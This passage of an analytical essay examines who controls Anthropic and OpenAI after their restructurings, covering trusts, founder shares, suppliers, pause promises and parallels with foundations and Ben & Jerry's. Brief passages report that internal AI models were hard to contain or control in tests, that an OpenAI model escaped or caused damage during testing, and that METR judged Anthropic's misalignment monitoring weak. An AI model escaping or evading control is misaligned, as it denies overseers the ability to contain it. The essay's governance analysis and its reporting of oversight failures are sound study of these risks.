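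The founders' control ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. Ordinary stockholders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust's right to elect directors has no end date. If the trust lost its share, Anthropic's charter would still require directors to follow the provisions on public benefit.

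### Suppliers who own shares

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. After the two sales, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, not counting some extra shares the banks could sell. Neither has a general vote, but both provide computing power that Anthropic needs, which makes them superstakeholders, as Microsoft was at OpenAI.

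Their contracts may influence Anthropic more than their votes would have. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Such targets are therefore part of Anthropic's financing, regardless of its directors' views.

Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Zinner. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. With the money from the listing, Anthropic could survive delaying one model by a few months. A long pause would be much harder, because Anthropic would still have to make these payments while losing customers to rivals.

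Zinner adds that the suppliers' rights do not show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

### If the trustees want a delay and the founders do not

Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. They cannot simply forbid it. Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They would have to work through the board:

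1. The trustees advise the company to wait. The founders can ignore them.
2. The trust's four directors propose a delay. If all four agree, they outvote the other three.
3. If one of the four refuses, the trustees can remove and replace that director.
4. If the chief executive defies the board, the directors can dismiss him.

The founders' 50.1% does not let them remove the trust's directors. Their best formal option would be to ask employees to help overrule the trust. They could also threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, as happened at OpenAI and Zcash. A board that dismissed Dario Amodei might then have nobody to run the company.

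The trustees would also need to act quickly, because a company can release a model in a day. They left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. With that seat empty, the vote would have been three to three, and under the charter then in force Amodei could have decided it himself.

It is also unclear which decisions must go to the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for the board to decide on releases. Anthropic does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were both directors chosen by the trust. They are well placed to warn of problems, but Anthropic's trustees would have to act through a majority of directors, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has an express power to halt a release.

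### If the founders want a delay and the trustees do not

The founders have a much easier task if they are the ones who want caution. As chief executive and president, Dario and Daniela Amodei can hold a model back without a vote. The trust's four directors could order them to release it, and could dismiss them if they refused. But directors chosen to protect a safety mission would find it hard to justify replacing the chief executive for being too careful.

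Ordinary stockholders could not force the release of a model by voting, even if they all wanted it. They could sue over how directors balance profit and purpose if they held $2 million of stock. That is about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83, which many investment funds could easily own. Directors could reply that the law requires them to consider the people a model might harm, and a court would probably largely defer to their judgment.

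A stockholder who thought Anthropic was being reckless would have the same right to sue, but the model would probably be on sale long before a judge ruled.

Anthropic's structure is therefore fairly good at protecting a decision by the founders to wait. If they want to go ahead, the company will wait only if the trust's directors act together and the staff accept the result.

### The promise to pause

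Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set security and release measures for each. Anthropic promised that if its models were about to reach a level for which its safety measures were not ready, it would pause training until they were. The promise applied whatever competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe.

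Anthropic kept part of this promise in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give people meaningful help in making weapons of mass destruction, so it put the Level 3 protections in place before the release. But it met the security standard partly by narrowing it shortly beforehand, so that Level 3 no longer had to stop theft by certain employees who already had access to systems that handled the model.

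In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause. Version 3 of the policy separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now consider delaying development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Some of the security measures planned for the higher levels would be very hard for one company to achieve without government help. Tests had also proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped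 training models.

The point about testing is a good reason to revise the policy, because Anthropic could only have learned it by trying. The point about competitors is a weaker reason. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and the original promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic has in effect answered Hart and Zingales's question about worse rivals by deciding that it may keep training as long as it is more careful than those rivals.

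The new condition also leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgment, because the company can avoid a delay if it believes that it is not in the lead. OpenAI can similarly avoid its promise to help a rival if it believes that it is ahead. If the two companies are roughly level, both could carry on without breaking their commitments.

Anthropic weakened a written commitment, so this is mission drift in the sense used for Mozilla's privacy promise. In its favour, Anthropic can defend the change by appealing to its original purpose, without mentioning its budget. The 2023 policy also already let the board make changes after consulting the trust, but nobody outside the company had to agree. The trust gained the right to its fourth director in the same month, but its growing power over the board did not preserve the promise. The trustees may have thought the change was wise.

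Anthropic seems to have kept to this position in its filing. Mowshowitz thinks the company is willing to accept outside evaluators inside the company even if others don't, but insists that other measures to slow AI development apply across the industry.

### Risk reports and doubts among the staff

Under the newer policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The reports partly replace fixed rules with arguments that outsiders can examine. METR examined one in October 2026, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

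METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

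That is a serious criticism, because limited capability stops being a safeguard as models improve. Anthropic deserves credit for giving a critic access to unflattering material. METR could publish its disagreement but could not delay a model, so the review tested Anthropic's openness more than its willingness to stop.

A month later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

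Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The first point is right, since a model can escape or cause damage during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. But it is hard to hold the company to the second. Under the 2023 policy, employees could have pointed to a written duty to pause if the required protections were not ready, whereas now they would mostly have to persuade the founders.

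The trustees have had no publicly known clash with the founders or with investors. They have used their power to elect directors, but nobody has shown that they can stop a model the founders want to release. The founders' 50.1% is also untested, as it had existed for less than three weeks by early December. If the doubts that Axios described are widespread, employees who want training to stop could refuse to vote with the founders to overrule the trust.

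## How far the record of foundations applies to AI companies

OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025, and the share that gives Anthropic's founders control is only weeks old. Neither has much of a record, so it is tempting to use the foundations' longer history to predict what will happen. That prediction relies on three claims:

1. The foundations faced pressures like those on AI developers.
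2. Particular safeguards explain which foundations kept their promises.
3. AI developers have those safeguards, or lack them.

The claim about pressure is the strongest. Mozilla relied on one customer, and Ruby Central feared losing a sponsor. Similarly, Anthropic buys computing power from two companies that own more than a quarter of it. Staff at both Zcash's main developer and OpenAI pressured a nonprofit board by threatening to leave.

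The claim about safeguards is weaker because several usually operated at once, along with some luck. ICANN's veto stopped the sale of .org, but a public campaign, an attorney general's letter and a pandemic that made large loans look risky all pushed ICANN towards using it. There is no way to test whether the sale would still have been stopped if one of these had been missing.

On paper, AI developers have some of the same safeguards as the foundations. Two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises, and Anthropic has trustees who own no stock in the company directly. But a safeguard that protects a software licence may work quite differently for a promise about a dangerous model.

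### Why an AI model is harder to protect than a licence

When HashiCorp restricted Terraform, users copied the last open version and kept developing it as OpenTofu, so they had the open software they wanted whatever HashiCorp did next. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this with their strongest models, because the companies keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and running a large model takes a great deal of computing power. Dissatisfied staff can leave and start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did after working at OpenAI. But leaving a reckless AI company does not protect anyone from its models, and the new company may add another competitor to the race.

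Engineers who leave an AI company can defeat its safety promise. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that if a company abandons a project as too dangerous, its engineers can take the idea to a rival or start their own company. Publishing the weights would restore the right to fork, but it would also let others remove the model's safeguards.

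The sums are also far larger. Anthropic's spending commitments for a single year are more than 140 times what Mozilla earned in royalties in 2023. But how hard a promise is to keep depends less on the amount of money than on how long the organisation could last without it. Ruby Central's whole open-source budget was $1.4 million, and one director still believed that defying a funder would close the organisation. Mozilla's net assets equalled about 2.7 years of royalties. The money that Anthropic expected from its share sales would cover about 20 months of commitments at the current rate, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic could therefore refuse a funder more easily than the size of its bills suggests, but its founders and staff have much more personal wealth at stake than Mozilla's ever did.

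Most foundations could keep their promises by doing nothing. CNCF didn't change the NATS licence, and Bitcoin's users kept running the software they had. A company that promises to pause has to interrupt its work while its competitors continue, and may have to do so repeatedly. The closest equivalent among the foundations is Mozilla's promise never to sell data, which Mozilla dropped rather than stop sharing some data with partners. OpenAI paused twice in 2026, so stopping is possible, but the foundations' successes probably make safety promises look easier to keep than they are.

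Outsiders also find it harder to see when an AI company breaks a promise. Firefox users noticed Mozilla's new terms almost at once because anyone could read them, but outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model. A stock market listing may help less than one would hope. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, describes large technology companies' compulsory filings as containing grand language about AI but little data. Meta's statement of AI risk for 2025 was only one sentence. Companies put more detail in voluntary reports, which they can stop publishing. Lawsuits can uncover internal documents, but usually only after someone is hurt.

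Governments could do the most to strengthen or weaken AI charters. A law that bound every developer would remove the best excuse for dropping a promise, which is that less careful rivals would carry on. A charter might also influence the law. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that the European Union's AI Act largely reproduces the system of rules, decisions and monitoring that Microsoft had built for itself. The resemblance suggests that a good policy could survive in law after the company that wrote it loses interest, though it doesn't prove that legislators copied Microsoft. But governments are also customers, and some want AI for military use. The Python Software Foundation could turn down a government grant with unwelcome conditions because it had never had the money. An AI company that already earned billions from a government would find it much harder to refuse such conditions.

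### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Most of the foundations had no outside shareholders. The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's was governed more like OpenAI than they were, because it had a profit-seeking owner and directors whom that owner could not choose.

Unilever agreed to this arrangement when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. It filled two of the eleven seats on the board. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only at the request of a majority of them. They had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand, and they could block uses of the name that they reasonably judged inconsistent with it. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the finances and operations, so the staff answered to Unilever rather than to the independent directors.

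For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont in 2008. The arrangement then broke down over Israel:

- In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.
- In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank.
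- In July 2022 and again in November 2024, the board sued Unilever.
- In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year.
- In December 2025 Unilever completed the transfer of Ben & Jerry's to a new company, Magnum. Magnum introduced a term limit that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct.

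Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Critics usually complain that such guardians give in to commercial pressure and do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. Nobody can measure a benefit to society well enough to reward guardians for achieving it, and investors cannot replace the guardians. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the board nearly destroyed the company, Altman returned anyway, and several safety-minded researchers later left. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration related to the dispute.

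The evidence of harm to investors is mixed. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in July 2021, but it had released disappointing results at about the same time. Fried and Reiter's source for the fall is a news article whose headline attributes it to rising commodity prices. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, but New York's fund held only $111 million of stock in a company worth about $150 billion. The lawsuits and bad publicity did have costs, though probably much smaller than the fall in market value.

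The claim about the mission has a similar weakness. Fried and Reiter argue that the historical mission included sustainable farming and philanthropy, but never a position on Israel. If they are right, the failed boycott did not reverse that mission, but it did show that directors who choose their own successors can gradually adopt a new one. That is a serious risk for a charter as broad as "benefits all of humanity".

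The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that the Ben & Jerry's directors had too little power. Unilever could give away the rights in Israel over their objections and cut off the charity's money, and Magnum could rewrite the rules on who was eligible to serve. A board that never costs investors money is also unlikely to be doing much to protect a mission, and Fried and Reiter accept that harm to investors does not by itself prove failure. OpenAI is a doubtful second example because the law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety.

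A federal judge has since weakened the directors' position. In August 2026 he dismissed seven of the ten claims in their second lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules.

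Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. In July the foundation had warned that it might not be able to keep operating without its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the changes would decide whether the brand "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". A company spokesperson answered that the appointments followed the merger agreement and that Ben & Jerry's remained committed to its progressive values.

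AI companies should probably worry most about who can enforce the rules. The attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them. Anthropic's legal advisers said in 2023 that the company and some groups of its stockholders could enforce the terms of its trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company but would be unlikely to sue those who let it take profitable risks.

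Before Anthropic's listing, Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because investors could end the trust. Investors now apparently need the founders' agreement to do so, which moves Anthropic closer to the arrangement Fried and Reiter warn against.

### Companies that belong to foundations

In Denmark, many more foundations control companies, including large ones such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used accounting data from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than the others. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen's study of 113 foundation-owned Danish companies, notes that earlier research found such companies as profitable on average as those with ordinary investors. *Foundation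 Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from several European countries and the United States, concludes that the form is financially sustainable and socially responsive, but adds that success requires good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

This is good evidence that a nonprofit owner doesn't have to ruin a business. It is weaker evidence about survival, because a sample of the largest companies leaves out any that failed or shrank. It also provides little evidence about whether a company would give up profit for its mission. Fried and Reiter explain why the best-known examples seldom face that choice.

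| Company | Guardian | Guardian's power | Guardian's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A charitable trust | About 80% of the votes | To support a school with the company's profits |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation | Appoints most directors | To give the company a stable base and fund research and other good causes |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000–2025 | Independent directors | Oversaw the mission and the brand | To protect a social mission |
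| OpenAI | A foundation | Appoints all directors and can halt releases | To ensure that AGI benefits humanity |
| Anthropic | A trust | Elects four of seven directors | To balance AI's long-term benefit to humanity with the interests of investors and others |

Hershey's trust needs the chocolate company to make money because the money pays for the school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs dividends to pay for research. OpenAI's foundation may have to block a profitable model, which the other two don't normally have to consider. But it also owns about a quarter of OpenAI and, like Novo Nordisk's foundation, can spend the proceeds on causes it likes. This is a reason for concern because the directors of OpenAI's foundation could come to see the company's profits as the main way to do good.

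The OpenAI Foundation shares most of its directors with the company, so it lacks the separation that seems to help such firms. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, since none of them was on the company's board in early 2026.

### Paying staff and suppliers without giving them a reason to rush

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders, but that the greater threat came from employees and suppliers whom the companies could not do without and had given shares. Start-ups pay in shares because they rarely have enough cash. An employee with only a salary mostly wants the company to survive, while one with shares gains much more from a great success and may therefore accept more risk. Share sales by employees valued OpenAI at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in early 2024. Without dilution, shares worth $1 million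 at the first valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million at the second.

The chapter considers several remedies:

- Employees could receive more shares after about three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if it did not. An outside body like Anthropic's trust could judge the results.
- The company could issue "social responsibility bonds", a loan that it need not repay if it achieves agreed public goals.
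- It could also issue "FLY paper", cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission.

Both kinds of debt would raise cash to pay staff and suppliers, so the company would need to give away fewer shares. They would also make drifting from the mission expensive. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its FLY paper would convert into another 25 million if the founders abandoned the mission. Every existing owner's share of the company, including the employees', would then shrink by a fifth.

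It is hard to decide when the founders have done so. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause and argued that the new policy served its mission better. Its lenders might have disagreed, and a judge would then have had to interpret a phrase such as "responsible development". Safety goals for employees raise the same problem. The chapter cites research which found that executives nearly always meet the social targets in their pay packages, so companies may be setting easy ones. Some dangers might also appear decades after the shares have paid out.

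*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also doubts that enough investors would buy such debt, partly because private companies can't sell to the general public. Anthropic's listing weakens that objection, but public-spirited lenders are unlikely to cover much of its $900 billion in commitments. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to companies. Fried and Reiter, who worry about guardians being too strong, reach a similar view. They expect guardians at one or two companies to do little good if unguarded rivals take up the projects those companies abandon.

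### Google and xAI

Google's 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons had much less protection. It was a company policy, so Google needed no permission from a regulator or court to remove it from its AI principles in 2025, much as Mozilla could delete its promise about data. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Google's parent company had published yearly progress reports on the principles since 2019. Those reports evidently did not oblige Google to keep the pledge.

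xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was a public benefit corporation in Nevada for about a year, in 2023 and 2024, before it became an ordinary corporation. The change is not proof that xAI became less careful, since PBC directors have so much discretion anyway. It does show that a company can give up the form quickly if its owners agree. OpenAI would find that harder, because its foundation has a veto over changes to the company's public purpose and the attorneys general are watching.

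These cases fit the idea that unprotected promises are easy to drop. But Google and xAI attract attention because they changed course, and a developer that kept an equally unprotected promise would have received little press coverage for it.

### Too few cases, and the wrong ones

The same problem affects the foundations. Suppose that 100 foundations come under pressure to abandon a principle. Ten of them fight about it in public, and five of those keep the principle. Of the rest, 60 quietly keep theirs and 30 quietly give way. A researcher who studies only the public fights will conclude that foundations keep their principles half the time, when the true figure is 65%. If 30 had quietly kept their principles and 60 had quietly given way, the public fights would look the same, but the true figure would be 35%. Reading more about the ten fights would not help the researcher tell the two cases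 apart.

Fried and Reiter have an even smaller sample. They found only three companies with guardians whose missions could conflict sharply with investors' interests, and investors were unable to remove the guardians at only two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Both arrangements broke down, but even if each had only a 22% chance of breaking down, both would do so about one time in twenty. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years without an open conflict, and OpenAI's arrangement lasted between four and five. That is two breakdowns in roughly 25 years of combined operation, which sounds much less alarming than two out of two.

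A better study would select foundations by a neutral rule, such as including every software foundation that began before 2015, and only then find out what happened to them. Dmitrenko's catalogue of software projects comes closest to this, despite its flaws.

Researchers studying AI companies cannot easily do the same, because there are few leading developers and their histories are connected. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI before he started xAI, and Google owns part of Anthropic. If several of these companies weakened their promises in the same year, they might all be reacting to the same competitor, so their decisions would be weaker evidence of a general pattern than the same number of independent cases.
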